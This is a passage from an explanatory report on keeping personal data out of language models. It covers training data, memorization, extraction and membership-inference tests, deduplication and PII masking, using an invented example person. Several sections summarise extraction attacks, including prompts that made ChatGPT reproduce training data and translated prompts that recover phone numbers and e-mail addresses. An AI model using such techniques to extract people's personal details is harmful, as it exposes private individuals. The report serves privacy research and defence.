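# Where to protect personal data when a language model cannot be trusted to keep it private: training data, weights, output filters or legal liability

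## The problem, the five layers and the attackers

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models on collections of text too large for any person to read. Some of that text is personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name beside a home address, a CV, or a post about an illness.

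A language model can memorize some of its training data, and the developer then has no dependable way to remove that information or stop the model from producing it. Protection can be applied at five layers: the data before training, the training procedure, the finished model, the software around a deployed model, and the law that assigns liability afterwards. How much each layer can do depends a good deal on who is trying to get the data and what access they have.

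### How personal data gets into a model

Most of the personal data in training sets comes from the web. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traced how it reached a large public dataset of captioned images, and text follows much the same route. Someone uploads information to a website. A web archive copies the site; the best known is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that takes snapshots of the web. A dataset curator filters and cleans part of the archive, and a developer trains a model on the result. The person the information is about may have played no part in this, because someone else can upload it and sites scrape and repost one another's pages.

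In an invented example, a private individual named Hanne wrote about her epilepsy on a patients' forum. She signed with her full name and gave her phone number so that other patients could call her. Four other websites copied the post. Hanne can edit only the original, and if she deletes it, the four copies and the snapshots that archives have already taken will stay up.

Developers also buy or license text. In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, King and Saade (2026) give Google's licence for Reddit content as an example and list data brokers as another source.

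Users' chats can also become training data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large American developers as of May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train on users' conversations by default, and that the material may include health details and uploaded files. These policies change, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, now lists chats as training material where the user has opted in or sent them as feedback, or where the company has flagged them for breaking its rules. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, trains on conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The company's chart of privacy safeguards, OpenAI (2025), lists separating conversations from accounts and filtering out identifying details before training. A third person, such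 as a patient whose sister pastes a hospital letter into the chat and asks what it means, depends entirely on that filter.

Anthropic describes the personal data in its web crawls and other sources as incidental, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* makes the same claim about OpenAI's data. That is probably true, but it doesn't help Hanne, because a crawler that collects forum posts in general also collects hers.

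### Weights, memorization and extraction

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus the code that uses them. During training, the program predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in the text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to make the actual token slightly more probable next time. In an example from *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a model trained on enough fairy tales will probably rank "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a".

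Much of what the weights pick up this way is general, such as grammar, stock phrases, or what a phone number looks like. But no one could work out the number in Hanne's post from the words before it, so a model can predict its digits well only if the weights encode that particular string. Five copies give training five chances to push the weights toward doing so. King and Saade note that models may be more likely to memorize uncommon data and data that comes late in training.

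Memorization is the encoding of specific training text in the weights, so that someone can detect or recover it. Extraction is getting the model to output that text, word for word or nearly so. Cooper and Grimmelmann insist on this distinction because extraction only reveals memorization that already happened during training. Researchers have extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from language models (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025, *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*), though the amount varies a great deal with the model and the method.

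A trained model can be fine-tuned, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, usually to improve it at one kind of task. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again, so it can add memorized text as well as change how the model responds to questions.

Developers describe this differently. OpenAI states that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on", and compares a model to a teacher who can explain a subject without reciting the sources. That is a fair description of the file format, since nobody will find Hanne's post by searching the weights for her name, but it fails as an assurance that a model won't reproduce its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce an exhibit from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, which sets output from GPT-4 beside one of the newspaper's articles. Long passages match with only scattered changes.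 OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the product to get them. That reply concerns who prompted the model and how, and doesn't explain how the model could supply the passages unless the weights encoded them. OpenAI's own chart also lists extra training to make models repeat training data less, which would be unnecessary if they never repeated it.

### Why a model cannot be trusted to keep data private

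Saying that a language model cannot be trusted to keep personal data private means that its developer cannot reliably remove a fact from the model on request or stop it from outputting a fact that its weights encode.

The first difficulty is removing Hanne's post. In a database, the post would be a row that an administrator could find and delete without changing the others. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that a model allows nothing comparable because no one can cleanly identify which weights encode a given training text, let alone delete the text from them. The sure way to remove the post's influence is to take it out of the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Somebody also has to find all five copies first, in a dataset that nobody has sorted by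 person. Even perfect retraining removes only what the model learned from the post. The new model may still generate Hanne's phone number if it has processed a great many others.

A developer can withhold personal data by training a model to decline questions about private people, or by putting a filter between the model and the user. Either measure makes disclosure less likely without ruling it out. King and Saade point out that blocking Social Security numbers is relatively straightforward, but that it is hard to block information by context, such as anything touching on mental health, without suppressing too much. A filter for specific facts also needs those facts to compare against, so the developer has to keep the data Hanne wants gone.

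The developers' own offers have similar limits. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says users can request the removal of certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, but does not mention removing it from the model. Anthropic promises a reasonable effort to correct false output about a person, but warns that the complexity of the models may prevent it.

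### Disclosure, inference and false statements

Disclosure is the release of a true fact from the training data, such as when someone asks about Hanne and gets her number or her diagnosis. Revealing that a person's record was in the training data can itself be disclosure. *Privacy considerations for LLMs and other AI models* (2025) gives the example of models trained on the data of substance abuse victims, where membership alone is sensitive. Working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data is called membership inference.

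A model can also produce a fact about a person that no training text about them contains. Suppose the developer had removed every copy of Hanne's post. A user enters what they already know about her, such as her age, a drug she takes and the year she gave up driving, and the model outputs "epilepsy" because other patients' texts link those details to that illness. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model retrained without a person's data still reveals that person's health status. This harm, inference of an unstated fact, is the main reason to think that privacy involves more than memorization.

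False statements are harder to trace to a source. Barberá and Popa-Fabre cite the case of a German journalist who often covered criminal trials and whom a chatbot falsely described as the perpetrator of the crimes he had reported on. His name had appeared near those crimes in many articles, and the model wrongly linked him to them as the perpetrator. If that explanation is right, the articles could all have been accurate, and a developer would have no false sentence to delete. Similarly, a model could attribute to Hanne an illness that another patient described in the same forum thread.

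These harms can look alike to the user. If a chatbot puts a phone number beside Hanne's name, the user cannot easily tell whether the model memorized it, guessed it correctly, or made up a number that belongs to a stranger.

### The five layers

Personal data meets the layers in this order.

1. Training data. Curation means choosing, deduplicating, masking or rewriting data before training, and it could stop a fact from ever reaching the weights.
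2. Training procedure. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one protected unit of data, such as a document, can change the probability of any outcome of training; it could stop a text that curation missed from leaving a recognisable mark on the model.
3. Finished weights. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set, and it could stop a fact from coming out after somebody complains, without the cost of retraining.
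4. Deployment filters. An output filter is software outside the weights that checks or blocks what a deployed model produces, and it could stop a fact on its way to the user, whether the model memorized it or inferred it.
5. Legal liability. Courts and regulators can order changes, fine companies and award damages, and the prospect could stop developers from neglecting the other four layers.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is hard to assign to one layer. It takes effect at deployment, like a filter, but it is stored in the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change it.

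In practice, developers combine layers. OpenAI's chart starts with excluding websites that aggregate personal data, followed by deduplication, masking of personal details, refusal training, usage policies and a channel for removal requests. It does not include differential privacy or unlearning.

For Hanne, curation would have to catch all five copies, including any that a website has cut or reformatted, and recognise that the number belongs to a private person. Masking only the digits would leave her name next to her diagnosis. Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to find her post, but the limit would have to cover everything about her together, because a guarantee for a single document is weaker for someone who appears in five.

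Unlearning would begin only after she asked for it, and she would first have to discover that the model can output her details. The developer would then have to remove the effect of all five copies without damaging what the model learned from other patients. An output filter would have to recognise her number even when the model spells it out in words, and her diagnosis in any phrasing or language.

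The law would have to identify someone Hanne could hold responsible. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, that is the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. The forum, the four websites, the archive, the dataset curator and the model developer could each claim that another was responsible. Hong and colleagues recount a similar real case, in which a person found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a public dataset of image links and captions, and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's makers replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the makers hosted none of the images.

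### Five attackers

Here, an attacker is anyone who gets personal data out of a model, with or without bad intentions. Five kinds of access matter, and each gives the attacker more power than the one before.

The ordinary user types questions into a public chatbot, sees only what the filters let through, and may come across somebody's data by accident.

The persistent user pays for access and uses a program to send thousands of queries. Volume matters because the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step usually draws one at random. An ordinary user will almost certainly never see a continuation that appears once in ten thousand attempts, but someone who makes a million attempts should see it about a hundred times. The developer can still monitor this user's account and close it.

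The fine-tuning customer can change the model. Some developers let customers upload examples to train a private version, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. King and Saade warn that fine-tuning can weaken a model's guardrails even when the customer means no harm and the data is clean. It can also cause relearning, in which supposedly unlearned content returns after a little further training. Any filter that the developer runs outside the weights can still block the output.

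The weight holder has the model file, either because the developer released an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, or because somebody stole a closed one. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that a model is only one component of the system people use, and that filters belong to the system, so the weight holder does not have to run them. This attacker can also send unlimited queries, fine-tune the model at will and inspect the weights directly, and the developer cannot stop this by closing an account. The developer also cannot recall the file, so later deletions do not affect the attacker's copy.

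The version comparer holds two copies of the weights, from before and after a deletion. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model in March and its corrected release in June has both without stealing anything. Differences in how the two versions respond can point to what the developer removed, so Hanne's deletion request could help single out her post among billions of texts.

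## How much personal data can be recovered, and how anyone can tell

Researchers mostly measure extraction on models whose training data is public, because they need the original text to check the output. Published rates for real e-mail addresses and phone numbers range from almost zero to about one in six. The studies tested different models, gave them different amounts of context, and counted different things as a success.

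### The standard test

The usual measure is discoverable extraction, which Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe and then criticise. It works like this:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens as a prompt.
3. Have it generate 50 more, choosing the most probable token at every step (greedy sampling).
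4. Count the passage as extracted only if all 50 match the original.

They ran this test on 10,000 passages from the e-mails of Enron, a collapsed energy company. The models came from Pythia, an open family trained on the Pile, a public training set that includes the e-mails. The model with 1 billion weights reproduced 0.76% of the passages, the 2.8-billion model 1.3% and the 12-billion model 3.07%.

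The test is easy to run, but it misses a lot. If the model changes one word of Hanne's post and then gives her phone number correctly, the test records no extraction. Some researchers therefore count output that is within a set number of edits of the original, as Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*. This still misses cases where the model gives her diagnosis in entirely different words.

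Greedy sampling also misses text that the model would produce fairly often under normal use. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the correct token was the most probable at each of the first 36 steps but the second most probable at the next, so greedy sampling chose a wrong token and departed from the passage. With random sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so a user would need about six tries on average.

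### Counting more than one try

Their alternative, probabilistic extraction, measures how many tries an attacker would need. Suppose a model outputs a secret with probability *q* on each try. The chance that *n* independent tries all miss is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one hit in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 90% takes about 2,300 tries.

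The tester doesn't have to run all of these, because multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the secret's tokens gives *q* after a single pass. An attacker has to run them and then work out which output is right, though calling a phone number is enough to check it.

With this kind of sampling, the 2.8-billion-parameter model could ever reproduce 9.04% of the Enron passages and the 12-billion-parameter model 16.07%, several times the greedy rates. Because a model given enough tries will produce almost anything by luck, Hayes and colleagues ran the same measurement on 10,000 e-mails from outside the training data. Luck explains little of the result, since with half a million tries and a required success probability of 90%, the 2.8-billion-parameter model would reproduce 4.4% of the training passages but only 0.3% of the outside e-mails.

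The standard test can also overstate the risk. Someone who wanted a 99.9% chance of success would need more than 169 tries per passage before the 2.8-billion-parameter model's extraction rate matched its rate under greedy decoding. A developer who limits queries can keep an ordinary user well below that number. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies the same measure to books.

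### Early results on GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorized passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only prompts, according to Xiong and colleagues. In a 2023 paper, Carlini's group found that the amount of memorized text they could extract grew with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in training, and the length of the prompt. The growth was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling added a similar amount.

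Training data can be extracted from models trained to hold a conversation, as well as from models like GPT-2 that only continue text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found prompts that made ChatGPT stop conversing and simply continue text. It then produced up to 150 times as much verbatim training data as under typical use. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *TRAP* that the text recovered in the GPT-2 and ChatGPT studies included contact details. Others have since extracted long passages of books from deployed products.

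### Names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses

With real web text, it is hard to know how many copies of a fact a model was trained on, or whether it could have guessed the fact. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by planting biographies of invented people in the training data. Each biography had nine details, such as a birthplace, a university and an e-mail address, and was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

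They then simulated attackers with different amounts of prior knowledge. The model had 8 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of it could recover the missing detail almost every time. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. Results also varied by type of detail, so a model could memorize one fact from a biography but not another.

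A second experiment used differently worded versions of each biography instead of identical copies, and attackers could still recover the details. When the number of copies was high, the attacker with only a name did better against this 8-billion-parameter model than against the one trained on exact duplicates. If the websites that copied Hanne's post reworded it, her details could still be recovered, and a test that looks for 50 matching tokens would not detect this.

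In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that many reported leaks of real data are just good guesses. They collected e-mail addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, a public web dataset, and gave three multilingual models the 100 tokens before each one. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, reproduced 1.08% of the e-mail addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

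Most of those prompts already contained something close to the answer. When the model completed an e-mail address correctly, the prompt contained a string matching about 90% of it on average, compared with 50% when the model failed. For phone numbers the figures were 85% and 18%, and the high overlap in successful cases was often due to a fax number just before that differed by a digit or two. Where the overlap was small, success fell to nearly zero in every language. Prompts built around a person's name recovered about 0.06% of e-mail addresses, mostly Gmail addresses derived from the name.

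This is a fair criticism of any study that counts hits without a control. It is less relevant to harm, since a stranger who guesses Hanne's e-mail address can still write to her. Luo and colleagues also left out fine-tuned models and attacks designed for personal data.

Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) found far higher counts in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They prompted seven models with the 200 tokens that preceded a Twitter handle, e-mail address or phone number in English web passages from the Pile, then repeated the test with the prompts translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how many details they recovered from two of the models, the mainly English GPT-J and Meta's multilingual Llama 3.2.

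| Detail | Passages | GPT-J 6B, English | GPT-J 6B, French | Llama 3.2 3B, English | Llama 3.2 3B, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handle | 9,005 | 1,020 | 426 | 548 | 492 |
| E-mail address | 4,695 | 726 | 121 | 329 | 195 |
| Phone number | 3,000 | 495 | 18 | 388 | 111 |

GPT-J completed 16.5% of the phone numbers in English but hardly any in French. The multilingual models did much better across languages. In the best cases, translated prompts recovered 91.4% of the handles that had leaked in English, 69.2% of the e-mail addresses and 28.6% of the phone numbers. The models had probably not trained on the translations, since a web search for a sample of 200 translations of each type found no exact match.

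Most of the original hits seem to have come from memorization, although the model could have guessed some from the names and context that remain in a translated passage. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the prompts in English, they got only a quarter to a third as many handles and e-mail addresses, whereas guesses based on someone's name should survive a paraphrase. A developer who checks for leaks only in English will therefore undercount them.

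It is hard to say why these rates are so much higher than those of Luo and colleagues, since the models, source text and prompt length all differ. Both set-ups are also somewhat artificial, because someone who has the 200 tokens before Hanne's phone number usually has the number too, unless the page has gone offline or a later copy blacks out the digits.

Two other results suggest that leakage depends on a model's size and how it generates text. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models revealed more personal data even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning consistently increased the amount in models with fewer than 4 billion weights, but did not consistently do so in those with 8 to 12 billion. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary models with diffusion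 language models, which fill in masked tokens across a passage instead of writing from left to right. Given the same prompts, the diffusion models leaked substantially less personal data.

### Membership inference

Even if a model never outputs Hanne's post, it may predict the post slightly better than it would have without training on it. Membership inference looks for that difference. The simplest tests measure the probability the model assigns to a document and classify the document as training data if that probability is above some threshold. But plain and formulaic text is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it, so stronger tests compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the document.

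Researchers usually report a score called AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training document above a random outside document. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test can have a respectable AUC and still be useless against an individual, so the better studies also report how many training documents it identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of outside documents.

Many earlier successes at detecting training text were misleading because the researchers had compared older text from the training data with newer text from outside it. A classifier with no access to the model could separate the two by topic and style. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. They tried 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68. Scores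 rose with model size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off at 32 billion.

More computing power improves membership inference only up to a point. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, yet AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. Of the 1,000 documents that the test ranked most confidently as members of one model's training set, 713 were members. None was realistically extractable, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of extraction. Membership tests and extraction attacks therefore reveal different things, and a person can be exposed to one without the other.

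The cleanest experiment so far is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026). They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair at random. They then re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model with the chosen documents inserted. The official model had been trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so it was a nearly perfect reference, better than any real attacker would have.

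For documents inserted once, the test's AUC was 0.767, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it identified only 3.8% of members. If one document in 500 is a member, more than 99 of every 100 documents flagged at that rate will be non-members. A flag would therefore be too weak as evidence to tell Hanne that a model had trained on her post.

Some texts were easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the test caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The share caught also rose with the number of copies. For scientific papers, it was 6% with one copy, 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, although each figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Hanne's post is short and has five copies, so it may be easier to detect than the average suggests.

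Training on a whole collection of texts is easier still to detect. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had done so, at the usual 5% significance level. A patients' forum could perhaps show that a developer had used its posts, even if no single patient could show this for their own posts. The forum would need a close reference model and comparable posts that it knew the developer had not used.

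### Planted test strings

A developer can measure memorization more easily by planting a canary, a unique string added to the training data on purpose. Suppose the developer adds the sentence "the locker code is" followed by a random five-digit number. After training, the developer has the model score all 100,000 possible codes and ranks them. If the model learned nothing about the code, the real one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ranking first. A first-place ranking is therefore strong evidence of memorization, even if the model never outputs the code.

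The invented biographies in *Hubble* work on the same principle. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, simple membership tests did little better than chance when a biography appeared once in the training data, reached an AUC of about 0.9 at 16 copies, and were perfect or nearly perfect at 64. Canaries must be planted before training, so they can't help an outsider worried about an existing model. They also show only what happened to the planted strings, and a random code may be easier or harder to memorize than a real person's details.

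### Why a failed attack proves little

If a researcher extracts a person's phone number from a model and can rule out guessing, the model has leaked it. A failed attempt is inconclusive, because the model may not contain the number or the attack may have been too weak.

The second explanation is often right. Banaei and colleagues compared tests on the same documents and the same model. Their best test without a reference model scored an AUC of 0.566, while the test with one scored 0.767. Someone who ran only the weaker test would have concluded that a single copy of a document leaves almost no trace in the model.

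Changing the question can matter as much. Wei and colleagues planted chat logs under random usernames. The model's answers were close to random when they asked which of ten character descriptions fitted each username. When they asked instead which of ten usernames fitted a description, accuracy reached 34% in the best case, compared with 10% for guessing. They describe all such evaluations as lower bounds on what a model has memorized.

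A failed attack is some evidence that personal data is safe if the attack is much stronger than any a real attacker could run. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained thousands of reference models, and their results set a reasonable upper limit on what tests of the same kind can achieve with less compute. But that limit covers only one method on fairly small models, and someone who holds the weights can wait for a better method. This is a problem for a developer who has to show under European law that the likelihood of extracting personal data is "insignificant".

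### Low averages

Developers can fairly reply that the average person has little to fear. Most text appears only once or a few times, and models seldom memorize such text well enough to repeat it. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies left a weaker trace in a larger training set, and that a model forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Commercial models train on far more data than the models in that study, but they are also much larger, and larger models memorize text after fewer copies.

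A low average rate of recovery can still affect many people. If one person in 10,000 had a phone number that could be extracted from a model, and the training data included 100 million people, 10,000 people would be exposed. Those most at risk are people whose details appear many times in the data. Other people often made the copies, so even someone who posted their details only once can be in this group.

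People with unusual details face a different risk, especially when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small set of records. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied this with student essays, invented job applications and medical cases. A common precaution is to stop training when the model's average performance on held-out examples peaks. They found that this removed much of the memorization but helped least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise ordinary text, such as an identity number or an uncommon diagnosis.

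They also cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models in which the membership test barely beat chance overall but was almost perfect for some patients, disproportionately those from under-represented groups. A few people at near-certain risk hardly change an average taken over thousands, and the same is true for language models.

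## The case for keeping personal data out before training

Nobody can extract personal data from a model that never learned it. If no copy of Hanne's post reached the training data, a user could not recover it with a million queries, and neither could someone who has the weights and waits ten years for a better attack. Comparing the model before and after a deletion would not reveal the post either, because the developer never had to delete it.

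Curation is also easier to check than protections applied later. A developer can search a dataset for Hanne's phone number and get a definite answer, at least for the formats searched, whereas a failed attempt to extract the number from a model proves little. Curation also benefits every model trained on the curated data. Hong and colleagues make this argument about CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions that users have downloaded more than two million times. They think addressing the problem in the dataset may achieve more than addressing it separately in each model trained on it.

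King and Saade want policymakers to require developers to remove specific types of personal data from scraped text, even where privacy law exempts that data because it is public. OpenAI has said that its models should "learn about the world, not about private individuals". *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering as common practice and cites Google's Gemma models as an example.

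None of them relies on curation alone. King and Saade also recommend suppressing outputs, and OpenAI warns that its masking tool does not make text anonymous. The argument assumes that the model never sees the personal data, so its strength depends on how much gets past each cleaning step.

### Leaving out sources and honouring opt-outs

The crudest step is to leave out whole websites, such as those that compile profiles of private people. This works however the facts are worded, because it doesn't rely on software to recognise a phone number or a diagnosis. But it also removes everything else on the site. Leaving out Hanne's forum would protect her there, but the training data would lose thousands of posts in which patients describe side effects and what helped.

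Excluding certain sites also misses personal data on ordinary sites. Hong and colleagues matched 168 résumés in a sample of CommonPool to real people, and 134 of those résumés came from the image servers of Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare. Of 22 captions that gave someone's full name and sexual orientation, eight came from news sites, which few developers would exclude to avoid such captions.

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, and Common Crawl respects such requests. But Hanne can't make that choice for a site someone else owns, and a request has no legal force of its own and affects only later crawls. CommonPool draws on snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023. According to one of its developers, the program that downloads CommonPool's images does not follow current site-wide restrictions, though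 it does follow tags on individual images.

People can sometimes opt out themselves, as on Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool and connects to a tool for finding and removing one's own data. Hong and colleagues doubt that this amounts to meaningful consent, since people must first know that the dataset exists and that they are in it. Such a tool can also help a stalker. California has a better system for data brokers. Residents file a single request on a state platform, and every broker operating in the state must honour it. King and Saade want opt-outs to be that simple. For chats, they would instead have developers train only on conversations whose users have opted in.

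### Deduplication

Most web datasets already leave out exact copies of whole pages, but they still contain passages repeated within otherwise different pages, such as a forum post copied onto four other sites. To find these passages, a program can list every position in the dataset and sort the list alphabetically by the text that follows each position. Sorting puts identical passages next to each other, so the program can find them in one pass through the list.

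The best-known evidence for doing this comes from Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They generated text without a prompt from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, then counted how often passages from the training data appeared in it. A passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy, which suggests that a passage's frequency in the output grows with the cube of its number of copies. At that rate, five copies of Hanne's post would make it about 125 times as likely to appear as one copy would.

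They also compared two models with 1.5 billion weights, one trained on the web dataset C4 and the other on a version without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples each, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data and the second reproduced 68,090, which is 95% fewer. Deduplication did not make the model worse at predicting text, and it made training faster.

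These were small models by today's standards, and it is uncertain how sharply leaks increase with the number of copies. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, found that twice as many copies of a personal detail led to about twice as many leaks. Both studies suggest that fewer copies are safer, and their rates may differ because Lukas, Salem and colleagues studied only personal details in fine-tuned models, while Kandpal and colleagues studied passages of any kind in models trained from scratch.

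Deduplication still leaves one copy of Hanne's post. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication is not enough to remove bank passwords or medical records, which should never be in training data. Exact matching also misses reworded copies, and *Hubble* showed that models can memorize those too. The deduplicated model produced few training passages, but they were almost as easy to identify as the ordinary model's. The strongest membership test scored an AUC of 0.87 for the deduplicated model, against 0.88 for the ordinary one.

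### Finding and masking identifiers

To mask the name and phone number in the last copy, a developer needs software that can find them. The oldest method uses pattern rules, which look for fixed formats, such as a string with an @ sign, and often for a nearby keyword. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio combines such rules with a trained name recogniser. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio's rules caught some e-mail addresses and phone numbers that trained name recognisers missed entirely. But the rules also flag harmless text. Hong and colleagues found that Presidio marked random strings of digits as identity or account numbers.

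Trained taggers are fairly small neural networks that use the surrounding words to label each token as part of a name, an address or other personal data, or as none of these. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a tagger anyone can download, has 1.5 billion weights and covers eight categories of personal data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a tagger less than a tenth of that size. At a low false-alarm rate, it found more identifiers than larger competitors in 11 of 14 comparisons. But it covers only 12 structured identifiers, such as phone and passport numbers, so it would not flag Hanne's name or diagnosis.

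A developer can also have a general language model list the personal details in each passage. *PRvL* (2025) argues that these models make better use of context, so they can find details that pattern rules and ordinary taggers miss. For instance, a language model might recognise a phone number written out in words. But running one over billions of pages is expensive, so it makes more sense as a second check on passages that a cheaper tool flags as uncertain.

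The developer then has to decide what to replace each personal detail with. A blank mask reveals the least. A label such as "name" keeps the sentence readable, and a consistent pseudonym for each person also preserves who did what. Lukas and colleagues point out that a pseudonym makes it easier to collect everything said about one person and work out who they are.

### How much the detectors find

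A detector's recall is the share of the personal details in a text that it finds, and its precision is the share of its detections that are correct. OpenAI reports 98% recall and 94% precision for Privacy Filter on the public benchmark PII-Masking-300k. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the tool on 32 other test sets without adapting it to any of them and usually got lower figures. The table adds results from *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which presents a competing tagger, and *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark that grades details by how sensitive they are.

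| Detector | Text | Recall | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | PII-Masking-300k | 98% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | AI4Privacy | 85% | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | Medical | 82% | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | Nemotron-PII | 70% | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | Financial, English | 49% | Uppala |
| GPT-4o | Medical | 95% | Uppala |
| GLiNER2-PII | Legal | 72% | *GLiNER2-PII* |
| GLiNER2-PII | Medical | 68% | *GLiNER2-PII* |
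| Presidio | Most sensitive details | 7% | *REDACT* |
| GPT-4.1 | Most sensitive details | 74% | *REDACT* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Most sensitive details | 77% | *REDACT* |

Some of these misses are technicalities, because Uppala counted a detection only if it began and ended at exactly the right character. A mask that covered a phone number plus the bracket before it would count as a failure. The *GLiNER2-PII* comparison gives Privacy Filter a recall of 64% to 67% on legal and medical text, well below Uppala's figures for the same tool.

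The benchmarks also contain errors. Hsu and Berlin relabelled one and found that, in five categories, most of the supposed identifiers had no context to support the label. One sentence just told somebody to bring "YV9022888", which the benchmark counted as a passport number. *RedactionBench* (2026) adds that each tool tends to do best on the benchmark that uses its own categories. So I would not be surprised if a developer who tuned a detector to its own data did considerably better than the table suggests, though the developer could not assume 99%.

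Filters with high recall also mask useful text. On the medical texts, Privacy Filter's precision was 32%, or about two wrong masks for every correct one. That figure is partly unfair, because the benchmark counts only details about the text's author, so masking another patient's name counts as a mistake. But the filter does mask too much, even in the sample e-mail that OpenAI uses to demonstrate it, where it masks a product's launch date.

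### What masking does to a model

Lukas and colleagues tested whether masking personal data stops leaks. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without masking 21 kinds of detail. The larger model they examined most closely let an attacker extract 23% of the personal details in the unmasked training data. An attacker given a sentence with a name blanked out and 100 candidate names chose correctly 70% of the time. Masking reduced these figures to 0% and 1%.

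The count of zero leaks is hard to believe, because the same taggers masked the training data and counted the leaks. A name they missed in the first step could also go unnoticed in the second. Taggers found 84% to 93% of the personal details in hand-labelled court cases when they were trained on similar labelled text, and 77% otherwise. Lukas and colleagues conclude that masking cannot fully prevent leaks.

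Masking also did little to hide whose case was in the training data, since someone who knows the facts of a case can recognise it without the names. A membership test scored an AUC of 0.96 on the unprotected model and 0.82 on the masked one.

Masking personal details in the training data raised perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, from 9 to 16, so the model was clearly worse at predicting court cases. But masking only the output of the unprotected model already raised perplexity to 14. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from no longer predicting personal details, which was the purpose of masking.

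### The arithmetic of missed details

If a dataset contains a billion identifiers, a detector that finds 99% of them leaves ten million in the data, and one that finds 85% leaves 150 million.

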